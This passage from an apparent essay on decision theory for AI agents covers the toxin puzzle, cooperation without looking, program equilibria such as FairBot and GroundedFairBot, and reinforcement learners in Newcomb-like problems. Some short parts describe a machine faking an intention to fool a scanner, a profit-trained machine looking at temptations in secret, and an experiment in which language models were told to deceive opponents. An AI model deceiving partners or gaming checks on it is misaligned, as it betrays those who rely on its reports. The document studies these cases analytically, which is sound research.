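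Schwarz objects to the word "depends". If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means the kind of dependence that interests a causal decision theorist, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the result depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. He sees no independent standard by which FDT always does best.

The four functions give a partial answer. We can test whether a problem rewards a method by checking whether the expected payoff changes when we replace the agent's program, before the problem begins, with another that has the same policy. In Newcomb's problem, the payoff stays the same. This test makes sense for an engineer, who chooses the program before the prediction. But a causal decision theorist can reply that an agent standing in front of the boxes has no such choice, so a problem may still be unfair to rational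 acts even if it is fair to designs.

### An agent that its environment computes

The four functions also define the agent as separate from its environment. In practice, an agent runs on hardware that other things can read, alter or switch off. Orseau and Ring place the agent in its environment in two steps. They first store its code and memory there, where the environment can rewrite them, but let a separate device compute what the agent does next. They then remove the device, so the environment also computes the agent.

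One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. The agent starts as a square of cells, and other patterns may drift in and destroy it. Suppose the utility is 1 for every moment that a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. The best agent is the starting square whose heart survives longest on average. It might need to learn about its surroundings and avoid approaching patterns, but everything it does follows from the grid's rule.

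In general, Orseau and Ring define the value of a history of the agent's states as follows, where g is the weight given to each moment:

V(history) = sum over next states of P(next state | history) × [g × U(longer history) + V(longer history)]

The longer history is the old history plus the next state. The best agent is the starting program with the highest value among programs up to a certain length. As with bounded optimality, this program is best for the given probabilities but may not be best in every environment.

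The formula has no separate term for the agent's choice. Orseau and Ring write that only whoever or whatever defines the initial program, such as its programmers, exercises genuine choice, and that programmers are part of the environment too. The best program may contain no copy of the utility function, and it needs to reason about itself only as far as this is useful in its environment.

Orseau and Ring's account therefore fits the view that a designer should judge a machine by its results, whatever happens inside it. It also explains why an agent's reasoning could in principle affect those results. Every calculation is a physical event that changes memory, takes time and gives off heat, and something nearby might respond to it. But Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about the real environment to solve the equation. They also say that for narrow AI the framework may be a step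 backward from Russell's, since it makes the agent's actions harder to reason about.

### A reward for an intention

Few people would pay an agent just for having particular lines of code, but rewards for a state of mind are more familiar. In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), a billionaire offers a woman $1,000,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will scan her brain at midnight and pay her in the morning, and she can keep the money whether or not she drinks. He forbids tricks such as hypnosis or a contract that would punish her for not drinking.

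Suppose the illness is as bad for her as losing $1,000. She would earn:

- $1,000,000 if she intended to drink and then didn't
- $999,000 if she intended to drink and did
- nothing if she never intended to drink

By the afternoon, the money is either in her account or not, so she has no reason to drink. She can foresee this at midnight, and Kavka concluded that she will therefore find it hard to form the intention. The money gives her a good reason to intend to drink but no reason to actually do it, and people can't intend to do something just because they would be paid for intending it.

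For a machine, the result depends on what the scanner measures. If the scanner forecasts whether the machine will drink, the puzzle is a policy problem. Any machine that would drink after receiving the money earns $999,000, whether it follows a stored instruction, refuses to reconsider its plans or uses UDT. A machine that recalculates with CDT each afternoon earns nothing, like any other machine that wouldn't drink.

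Suppose the scanner only checks whether the machine's list of plans includes "drink at 3 p.m." One machine adds the entry at 11 p.m. and deletes it after breakfast, while another never adds it. Neither machine would drink in any situation, but the first earns $1,000,000 and the second nothing, so this is a program problem. It is doubtful whether an entry the machine is certain to delete counts as an intention. A billionaire who wanted to reward real intentions would have to check whether the machine would act on its plans, which would largely make the puzzle a policy problem again.

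### Cooperation without looking

People also judge each other by how they decide. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains this with a model called the envelope game.

Two players, whom we can call the helper and the partner, meet repeatedly. Each round has four steps:

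1. An envelope arrives that says how much the helper would gain by defecting. This temptation is low (c_l) with probability p and high (c_h) otherwise.
2. The helper decides whether to look inside.
3. She cooperates or defects.
4. The partner, who has seen whether she looked and what she did, continues the relationship or ends it. If he continues, there is another round with probability w.

When the helper cooperates, she gets a and the partner gets b. When she defects, she gets the temptation and he gets a negative amount, d. The low and high temptations are both larger than a, and the low one is more common. The partner would rather have no relationship than one with a helper who cooperates only when the temptation is low, because defection harms him so much that p × b + (1 − p) × d is below zero.

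If the helper always cooperates, she expects a + wa + w²a + …, which adds up to a/(1 − w). Suppose the partner leaves as soon as she looks or defects. Once she has looked, she has nothing more to lose, so she may as well take whatever temptation she finds. Never looking is therefore best for her if

a/(1 − w) ≥ p × c_l + (1 − p) × c_h

If the partner doesn't mind her looking and leaves only when she defects, she will know when the temptation is high. She then keeps cooperating only if

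a/(1 − w) ≥ c_h

Hoffman and colleagues show that each condition makes the corresponding pair of strategies an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The pair in which the helper defects and the partner leaves is also always an equilibrium.

For example, let a = 1, b = 1, d = −20, w = 0.9 and p = 0.9, with temptations of 2 and 30. Cooperating forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to the helper. That is more than the average temptation of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 but less than the high temptation, so she can keep up cooperation only by not looking. The table gives the helper's expected total first and the partner's second.

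| Helper's strategy | Partner leaves if she looks or defects | Partner leaves only if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates without looking | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| looks, then always cooperates | 1, 1 | 10, 10 |
| looks, cooperates if the temptation is low | 3.9, −1.1 | 20.5, −5.8 |
| always defects | 4.8, −20 | 4.8, −20 |

The first two helpers always cooperate, but if the partner leaves helpers who look at the temptation, the one who doesn't look earns 10 and the one who does earns 1. The partner has a reason to leave, because if he tolerated looking, the helper would do best by cooperating only when the temptation was low. She would then earn 20.5 and he would lose 5.8.

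However, if opening the envelope counts as an act, the two helpers have different policies. Others can observe an AI agent asking a rival firm for a quote before it honours an agreement. If the agent already has the quote and takes it into account, its program is what distinguishes it from an agent that ignores the quote. An engineer can prevent the agent from considering a quote it already has by never giving it one.

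Hoffman and colleagues assume that the helper can't look in secret, which is a stronger assumption than the example needs. Suppose that her partner notices only a fraction r of her looks, and that she defects whenever she finds that the temptation is high. Her expected total is then 3.9/(1 − 0.81 × (1 − r)), which is below 10 only if r is above about 25%. If he notices fewer looks than that, she gains by looking in secret, so a designer who trained a machine for profit alone might end up with one that did the same.

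People can come to cooperate without looking at the payoffs even if nobody works out why it helps. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, starting from thousands of random mixtures of strategies. Some populations ended up with everyone defecting, but others settled on cooperation without looking when its equilibrium condition held. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) extends the idea to people who won't meet again. Someone who doesn't look at the payoffs shows that a high temptation to defect won't sway her, which makes her a more attractive partner.

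### Experiments on uncalculating cooperation

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested whether people behave this way. In the first stage of their experiments, a participant could pay to help someone else. In the second, an observer decided how much money to entrust to this participant. The experimenters tripled the sum, and the participant chose how much to return, which measured their trustworthiness.

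In one experiment, participants could choose whether to find out exactly what helping would cost them. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. Some observers learned how the participant had decided, while others learned only whether she had helped. Participants were more likely to help without calculating when observers could see how they decided. Observers trusted these helpers more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating helpers were in fact more trustworthy. Jordan and colleagues conclude that people don't avoid calculation merely to save effort, since that wouldn't explain why they avoid it more when others can see how they decide.

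In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) repeated part of this work and extended it to punishment. Each of their five experiments had 1,306 pairs of participants. Participants read about a player who had entrusted 10 pence to someone else and got nothing back. Depending on the experiment, they could use some of their own 10 pence to help the victim or to punish the cheat. In three of the experiments, they initially knew only that this would cost between nothing and 10 pence, and in two of those three they could check the exact cost first.

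Participants who helped without checking the price were again more trustworthy, but the evidence that observers trusted them more was mixed. Punishers who hadn't checked were no more trustworthy than those who had. Among people who chose *not* to punish, however, those who hadn't checked were more trustworthy. Engeler and Raihani had predicted this because someone who refuses to punish without asking the price may simply dislike harming people, while someone who asks first may have found punishing too expensive.

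These results suggest that observers treat calculation as evidence of what a person would do in other situations, and that the evidence is sometimes weak. The stakes were only a few pence, and all the decision-makers were human. Hoffman and colleagues note that slow reactions, wider pupils and a faster heartbeat can reveal that a person is deliberating. A machine might compare every option in a millisecond and show no sign of it. Calculation also doesn't have to make a machine less reliable, since an engineer can build one that calculates what it would lose by keeping each promise and still keeps them all. Observers have reason to distrust such a machine only if they can't tell it apart from one that breaks its promises when it would lose a lot by keeping them.

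### Where the calculation should take place

In act and policy problems, the builder's own reasoning is enough if she can foresee the situations her machine will meet and store a good response to each. As with the farm controller, the machine has to reason for itself only when she can't do this. Suppose the stored response is wrong in a fraction f of decisions, and that each mistake loses L units that calculation would have saved. Calculating uses k units, and with probability v a partner notices and withdraws trust worth t. The machine should calculate every time only if

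f × L > k + v × t

For example, let f = 4%, L = 50 and k = 0.5. If nobody can see the machine calculate, it gains 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 units per decision by calculating. If partners notice 20% of the time and trust is worth 10 units, it loses 0.5 units. But a machine that could recognise the unforeseen situations and calculate only in those would gain 0.04 × (50 − 0.5 − 2) = 1.9 units per decision, minus the effort of recognising them. If that effort exceeded 1.9 units, or the machine missed most of the cases that mattered, the stored responses would be better.

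Visible calculation lowers the payoff most clearly under the conditions of the envelope game. Some temptations must be worth more than the relationship, defection must seriously harm the partner, and he must often notice when the agent looks. If the high temptation in the example were 8 instead of 30, it would be worth less than the relationship, which is worth 10, and the partner would have no reason to mind the agent looking. What the agent calculates also matters. Hoffman and colleagues observe that voters want politicians to consider how many people a war would kill, but not how it would affect their chances of re-election. Likewise, a client may want a machine to calculate carefully what would be good for her, but distrust one that calculates what its maker would gain by letting her down.

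An agent that never looks depends on someone else to notice when its rule goes out of date. In the envelope example, not looking benefits the helper only while high temptations occur in fewer than about 29% of rounds. If they rose to 30%, the average temptation would be 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 30 = 10.4, more than the relationship is worth, and she couldn't discover this during a round without opening the envelope. Her builder could review the averages from time to time without learning the temptation in any particular round. On Hoffman and colleagues' account, such reviews needn't destroy trust, because a helper who doesn't look responds to lasting changes in her temptations but not to the temptation in the current round.

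## Agents that can read one another's programs

In the envelope game, the partner learns only whether the helper looked. People who deal with a software agent could learn far more, because its owner can publish the whole program. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan (2026), Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to donate to other charities, and shows them the source code so that they can see how it will respond to what they do. Sharing source code is the best-studied case in which an agent's program can affect its results.

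### A prisoner's dilemma between programs

Suppose two players play the earlier prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004), each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. A computer gives each program the other's source code and runs them both, and each program's output is its player's move. This uses John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same.

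Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, since a player can't get more than 1 against such a program. But the players can now reach other equilibria.

### Cooperating with exact copies

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to J. V. Howard, who published it in 1988, before Tennenholtz's paper.

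The same device supports many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can produce any result that gives each player at least what she could secure against a hostile opponent, which is 1 in this game. For example, one player's program could always cooperate while the other's cooperates 60% of the time. The first player then gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the second gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. The first player has no reason to switch, because the other program would respond to any change by defecting.

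Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program that cooperates with its copies CliqueBot. Its weakness is that the copy must be exact. If one programmer adds a comment or an extra space, both programs defect and both players get 1. Oesterheld points out that the comparison would also fail if one programmer wrote the same rule in different words, such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Programmers who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but those who write complicated programs independently will hardly ever produce the same one.

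A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to cooperate with. Barasz and colleagues object that all the reasoning about which programs to trust would then happen outside CliqueBot, and they would like agents that can do some of it themselves.

### Cooperating on proof

The program *FairBot* looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since a program can be encoded as a number, these axioms can also be used to prove facts about what programs do.

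It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do when they meet, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their code. Each one's search seems to depend on the result of the other's, so one might expect both to fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and that all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

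The two programs cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □p means "Peano Arithmetic can prove p". Löb's theorem states that if Peano Arithmetic can prove "□p → p", it can also prove p. The formula □p → p means only that p is true if there is a proof of it, yet Peano Arithmetic can prove this about a particular statement only if it can prove the statement itself.

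Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof, which Vladimir Slepnev found, goes as follows:

1. By the first program's code, □B → A, and by the second's, □A → B.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, A and B are both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. Peano Arithmetic can prove step 3 by inspecting the code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
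5. Both searches find the proof they need, and both programs cooperate.

Each program searches for a proof about what the other's code will do, and such a proof exists before either program has acted, so neither has to wait for the other. The result depends on what the programs do by default. Suppose two programs instead cooperate *unless* they can prove that the other will defect. If A and B now stand for defection, the same five steps show that both will defect, even though this rule sounds more generous.

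*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) splits the claim that two FairBots are an equilibrium into the claims that they cooperate and that neither player gains by switching programs. The second is easy to prove. If a player switches to a program that defects against FairBot, there is no proof that the program cooperates (assuming that Peano Arithmetic proves only truths), so FairBot defects too and the player gets 1 instead of 2.

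Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot can cooperate with a version of itself written in another programming language. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. Their *PrudentBot* therefore also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

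A real computer can't search through proofs of every length, so Critch's FairBot considers only proofs of at most k characters. If k is too small, two of these programs find no proof and defect. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and uses it to show that the programs always cooperate when k is above some threshold. Two different programs will also cooperate if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and if each searches sufficiently long proofs when the other program is long.

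Critch's theorem shows that cooperation is possible for a finite machine, but that machine may not be practical. An alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters, so a program would need a much better method than checking them all.

### Cooperating by simulation

A simpler way to find out what another program will do is to run it. But if each program begins by running the other, neither finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program called ε-grounded FairBot, or GroundedFairBot. It cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

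Let ε be 0.05, and suppose that both players submit the program. One of them starts to run. With probability 0.05 it cooperates at once, and with probability 0.95 it simulates the other, which faces the same two possibilities. The chance of exactly n simulations is 0.95ⁿ × 0.05, so the expected number is

0.95 / 0.05 = 19

The chain reaches 100 simulations only about 0.6% of the time. It stops when a program cooperates outright, and every program above that one copies the move. Both players' programs therefore always cooperate, and each player gets 2.

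Against a program that always defects, GroundedFairBot cooperates 5% of the time. Its player gets 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 on average and the defector gets 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10. More generally, suppose the other program cooperates with probability q. GroundedFairBot then cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95q, and the other player's expected payoff is

1 − q + 2 × (0.05 + 0.95q) = 1.1 + 0.9q

This is highest when q = 1, so the best reply is to cooperate every time. (For any other ε, the payoff is 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q, so defecting is the better reply when ε is above one half.) A lower ε reduces a defector's payoff but requires more simulations. At ε = 0.01, a defector gets only 1.02, but two GroundedFairBots run 99 simulations on average.

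*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes simulation as more practical than proof. The paper notes that if the other program is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything about its output, but one can still run it.

Programs that rely on proof can also cooperate with programs that rely on simulation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that FairBot and GroundedFairBot cooperate in equilibrium. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that GroundedFairBot is certain to cooperate. If FairBot cooperates, GroundedFairBot is certain to cooperate too, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. A proof that GroundedFairBot is certain to cooperate would therefore make it certain to cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate.

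### Where the decision theory is

None of these programs reasons explicitly in decision-theoretic terms. Filan remarks that programs like CliqueBot don't compute expected utilities, because the programmer has already written in the response. FairBot reasons about its opponent, and GroundedFairBot makes a prediction, but neither compares the payoffs it would get from cooperating and defecting. The payoffs don't appear in their code, so if the reward for mutual cooperation fell from 2 to 0.5, two FairBots would still cooperate, even though each would get 1 if both defected.

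The payoffs matter when the players decide what to submit. The table shows the expected payoff to a player who submits the program on the left, with ε = 0.05.

| Submitted program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against CliqueBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Against GroundedFairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always defects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
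| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.10 |
| GroundedFairBot | 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.95 | 2 |

Suppose a player assigns a 40% probability to the other program being FairBot, 20% to GroundedFairBot, 10% to a program that always cooperates and 30% to one that always defects. Her expected utility is then 1.70 if she submits FairBot, 1.62 if she submits PrudentBot and 1.22 if she submits a program that always defects. If she instead assigns 10% to GroundedFairBot and 20% to the program that always cooperates, PrudentBot rises to 1.81 and FairBot stays at 1.70. She needs probabilities, utilities and a decision rule to choose which program to submit, but the program itself can run without them.

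The engineer can also reach this decision using CDT, because the other program reads hers, so her choice affects what that program does. In the earlier example of two engineers who had never met, the one who accepted CDT built a defector because the machines couldn't inspect each other.

CDT gives bad results if the program itself applies it at the last moment. Critch imagines two FairBots in separate rooms that print their moves at the same time. What one prints can't affect the other, so according to CDT each could gain by printing "defect". But if a program reasoned this way, its opponent would find no proof that it cooperates, so the opponent would defect too and the program's player would get 1. Critch concludes that CDT is inadequate for programs that can read each other. That is a fair criticism of CDT as a rule for the program, but a player who uses CDT to choose FairBot loses nothing.

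A program that calculated by FDT could cooperate, provided that the other program could verify that it would. Barasz and colleagues prove that FairBot and PrudentBot respond in the same way to any two programs that provably behave alike, so neither penalises calculation itself. But the amount of calculation can matter if the length of proofs is limited. If the shortest proof that a complicated program would cooperate is too long, FairBot defects against it, even though a simple program with the same policy would get 2. The outcome then depends on the program's procedure as well as its policy, so the player has a reason to submit a program that is easy to verify. GroundedFairBot only has to run the other program, so a complicated opponent takes longer to check, but complexity alone doesn't make GroundedFairBot defect.

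### Meeting an unfamiliar program

PrudentBot and GroundedFairBot are both well designed, and each would cooperate with FairBot, but their figures against each other are low because they fail to cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. GroundedFairBot cooperates with such a program 5% of the time, so no such proof exists, and PrudentBot defects, as it would against a program that cooperates with everyone. GroundedFairBot's simulation then shows PrudentBot defecting, so GroundedFairBot nearly always defects too.

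Barasz and colleagues describe a more general failure, using a series of programs that each require a more demanding proof than the last before they cooperate. Any program of the same general type as FairBot that defects against a program that always defects will not cooperate with any program beyond some point in the series. They also note that in games with several good outcomes, the design of programs like FairBot does not determine which one to choose.

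A program that compares expected payoffs as it runs could sometimes do better than FairBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. Suppose the other program cooperates 60% of the time if its opponent always cooperates, and otherwise defects. FairBot finds no proof of certain cooperation, so both defect and FairBot's player gets 1. A program that compared expected payoffs could cooperate and get 1.2 on average. It might also work out that an unfamiliar program was harmless, or that a longer search for a proof was worth the time.

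However, a program that accepts 1.2 gives other players a reason to offer no more than that, just as the CDT agent's willingness to take a cent in the ultimatum game invited a harsh demand. Flexibility helps most if the other program's author didn't know about it when she wrote her program. An agent can also be flexible without comparing utilities. FairBot, for example, copes with many programs its author has never seen by using only proofs.

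People who write such programs for competitions have often relied on cruder methods. Oesterheld recalls a tournament in about 2014 in which many entries searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words but defected anyway. Filan took part in a later tournament with strict limits on program length and running time, and found that simple checks of the text were better than nothing.

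### Language models as readers and authors

Large language models can now do some of this work. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well they read and write strategic programs. (An open-source game is one in which the players submit programs that can read each other.)

For the reading test, the researchers took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library. A model was given a strategy's code and had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all of 10 rounds against a program that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It was still right 84.2% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. Mistral Small, a weaker model, improved from 40.2% to 79.7% when they had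 it reason step by step. Strategies that involve chance were harder to predict.

This task is easier than reading an opponent in a program game, because the program that always cooperates doesn't react to anything. A player who relied on a reader that is wrong one time in eight would also sometimes cooperate with a program that defects against it, which FairBot never does. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes.

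For the writing test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used a single model, Kimi-K2, for both players. They told some players only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it was useful. Each player wrote a program to play 10 rounds of a game, saw the other's program and the results, and then wrote a new program, until it had written 10. They repeated this process 10 times for each pairing. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins and lose points if the opponent takes a coin of their colour.

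In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and came to resemble tit for tat. In both games, the programs used the opponent's code most at the start and much less later. Yet the players kept adapting. A second model, GPT-4o, judged that only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. So Kimi-K2 did most of its thinking about the opponent while writing, and the finished program mainly responded to moves. But these programs played each other for 10 rounds and could learn from earlier rounds. In a single-round game they could have relied only on the opponent's code, so the experiment doesn't show that reading it is unnecessary there.

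The programs were more complex in the Coin Game. One player told to deceive wrote a program that listed its possible moves, simulated a greedy reply to each, scored the results and chose the highest-scoring move. This comes close to explicit decision-theoretic reasoning, although the program assumed a single reply to each move instead of weighting several possible replies by their probabilities.

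Players instructed to deceive didn't earn much more than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate which kind of player would spread if successful kinds became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. These results come from one model and two two-player games. The players had full access to each other's code, which most real agents won't have. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment in which agents trained by reinforcement learning did not learn to cooperate even though they could see each other's policies.

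## What training and prompting produce in practice

Few working AI systems contain a decision rule that an engineer chose by comparing CDT with its rivals. Engineers train a system on rewards or examples, and how it treats predictors and copies of itself is mostly a by-product of that training. Researchers have tried to work out which decision theory such systems resemble by analysing learning algorithms, questioning language models and having them play games.

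### Learning the value of each act

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different acts and learns to repeat the ones that earn rewards. Many of these agents estimate the reward each act brings. They usually choose the act with the highest estimate, but occasionally try another in case it is better. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) studies what happens to such agents when the reward depends on their policy as well as on the act they take.

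They give the example of an engineer who tests a few self-driving cars by having them drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Careful driving may well get better results, because other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. But once thousands of these cars always drive carefully and everyone knows it, people start to cut in front of them, and journeys take much longer than the trial suggested.

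Their version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. The transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The agent takes only the opaque box with probability p. The predictor knows p, and fills the opaque box with that same probability. The expected rewards are:

- taking only the opaque box: 10p
- taking both boxes: 10p + 5

An agent that takes one box with probability p earns p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p on average, so the best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But when an agent takes one box 90% of the time, one-boxing earns it 9 on average and two-boxing earns it 14. It therefore takes both boxes more often, the predictor fills the opaque box less often, and the agent ends up with 5.

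The agent goes wrong because its occasional experiments work like a randomised trial. The predictor knows how often the agent will take both boxes but not on which occasions, so the opaque box is equally likely to be full whichever act the agent tries. The agent's estimates therefore measure the effect of each act under a fixed policy, which is what CDT uses to compare acts.

Bell and colleagues prove that if the policy of such an agent settles, it must settle on one that is *strongly ratifiable*, meaning that every act the policy takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. The proof assumes that the agent's estimates become accurate if its policy settles, and that it comes to choose the act with the highest estimate almost always. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time. Always taking one box doesn't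 qualify because, for an agent with that policy, taking both would bring 15 instead of 10.

A ratifiable policy can be bad in other ways. Suppose an agent plays a coordination game with a copy of itself, in which both get 2 if they choose A, both get 1 if they choose B, and neither gets anything if they choose differently. Always choosing B is ratifiable, since an agent that switched to A alone would get nothing. A learner can therefore settle on B and get half of what both copies would get by choosing A.

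The result also depends on what the predictor can foresee. If she predicts each individual act with 90% accuracy, one-boxing earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average and two-boxing earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6, so the same learning algorithm learns to take one box. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), standard learners facing versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma likewise learned the acts with the highest expected utility. Bell and colleagues think a predictor who knows only the probabilities is more realistic for AI, because a program's choices can look random to everyone else even if its code reveals how likely each choice is.

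An agent can also end up one-boxing if it stops trying every act. Its final policy then has to meet only a weaker condition, that all the acts it still takes are equally good, and any policy that always takes the same act meets it. So an agent that happened to take one box early on and never tried taking both again could earn 10 forever, but only because it never found out that two-boxing would have earned more.

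### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues also show that some agents never settle on a policy. In their version of Death in Damascus, Death knows how likely the agent is to be in each city and chooses his own city with the same probabilities. The agent gets 10 if it avoids him and nothing otherwise. If it stays in Damascus with probability q, the expected rewards are:

- staying in Damascus: 10 × (1 − q)
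- fleeing to Aleppo: 10q

These are equal only if q is one half, so tossing a fair coin is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best one, earning 5 on average.

An agent that takes its favourite act 90% of the time and the other act 10% of the time can't follow this policy. While it favours Damascus, Death usually waits there, and the agent's estimate for Damascus falls until Aleppo looks better. It then favours Aleppo, Death follows, and the process repeats. At any moment, its policy has an expected payoff of only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.8. The agent behaves much like the woman who keeps changing her mind under CDT, although it has no theory and only compares averages.

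Another common design, called softmax, chooses each act with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimate:

P(act) = exp(estimate / temperature) / sum over all acts of exp(estimate / temperature)

If two acts have estimated values of 6 and 5, the agent chooses the one with the higher estimate 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and almost always at a temperature of 0.1. Engineers usually lower the temperature gradually, so that the agent experiments at first and later uses what it has learned.

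Bell and colleagues tested this design on an uneven version of the problem, in which the agent still gets 5 if it meets Death in Aleppo. Let r be the probability that it goes to Aleppo. Damascus is then worth 10r and Aleppo 5r + 10 × (1 − r) = 10 − 5r. The two are equal at r = 2/3, where the agent's expected payoff is about 6.67, the highest of any policy. The simulated agents reliably found this policy as long as the temperature fell slowly enough. So a learner with no explicit decision theory can learn the best mixture of acts, provided that the best policy is ratifiable.

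In other problems, slow cooling isn't enough. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each act a third of the time. They prove that a softmax agent almost certainly never settles on a policy here, because its estimates push it away whenever it comes close to this mixture.

They also simulated a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, against an opponent who uses the same probabilities as the agent. An agent that always plays rock always draws and earns 0, which is the best possible average. But that policy isn't ratifiable, since paper would beat the opponent's rock. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which earns (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3, the worst average any policy can get.

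In the simulations, agents kept switching from one favourite move to another, and each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues suspect that the agents never settle but haven't proved it. The switching is good for the agents in this game. An agent that plays its current favourite 99% of the time loses only about 0.09 per round, because it usually draws.

These theorems cover simple agents that assign a value to each act. Bell and colleagues think most real situations are only partly Newcomb-like. They also mention agents that learn the value of whole policies instead of single acts. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent would compare 10 for always one-boxing with 5 for always two-boxing, and take one box. Bell and colleagues don't know how practical this would be for larger problems, where an agent has far more policies than acts to compare.

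### An agent that scores whole policies

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent that does compare policies. It is based on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory for agents whose models of the world are bound to be incomplete. Where the agent has no sound basis for assigning probabilities to several hypotheses, it keeps them all and judges each policy by its expected reward under the worst of them:

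value(policy) = minimum over the hypotheses h of E[reward | policy, h]

It then follows the policy with the highest value. The agent therefore reasons explicitly in decision-theoretic terms as it runs.

In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's policy and is right with probability α, which ranges from 50% to 100%. Always taking one box earns 10α dollars on average, and always taking both earns 11 × (1 − α) + α = 11 − 10α.

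| Predictor's accuracy | Always one box | Always both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 55% | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 75% | $7.50 | $3.50 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $1.00 |

The agent should therefore take one box if the accuracy is above 55% and both if it is below. Aryal and colleagues ran the agent for 1,000 episodes and report that it consistently chose the better policy and earned the corresponding reward. A CDT agent would take both boxes every time and earn the amounts in the last column.

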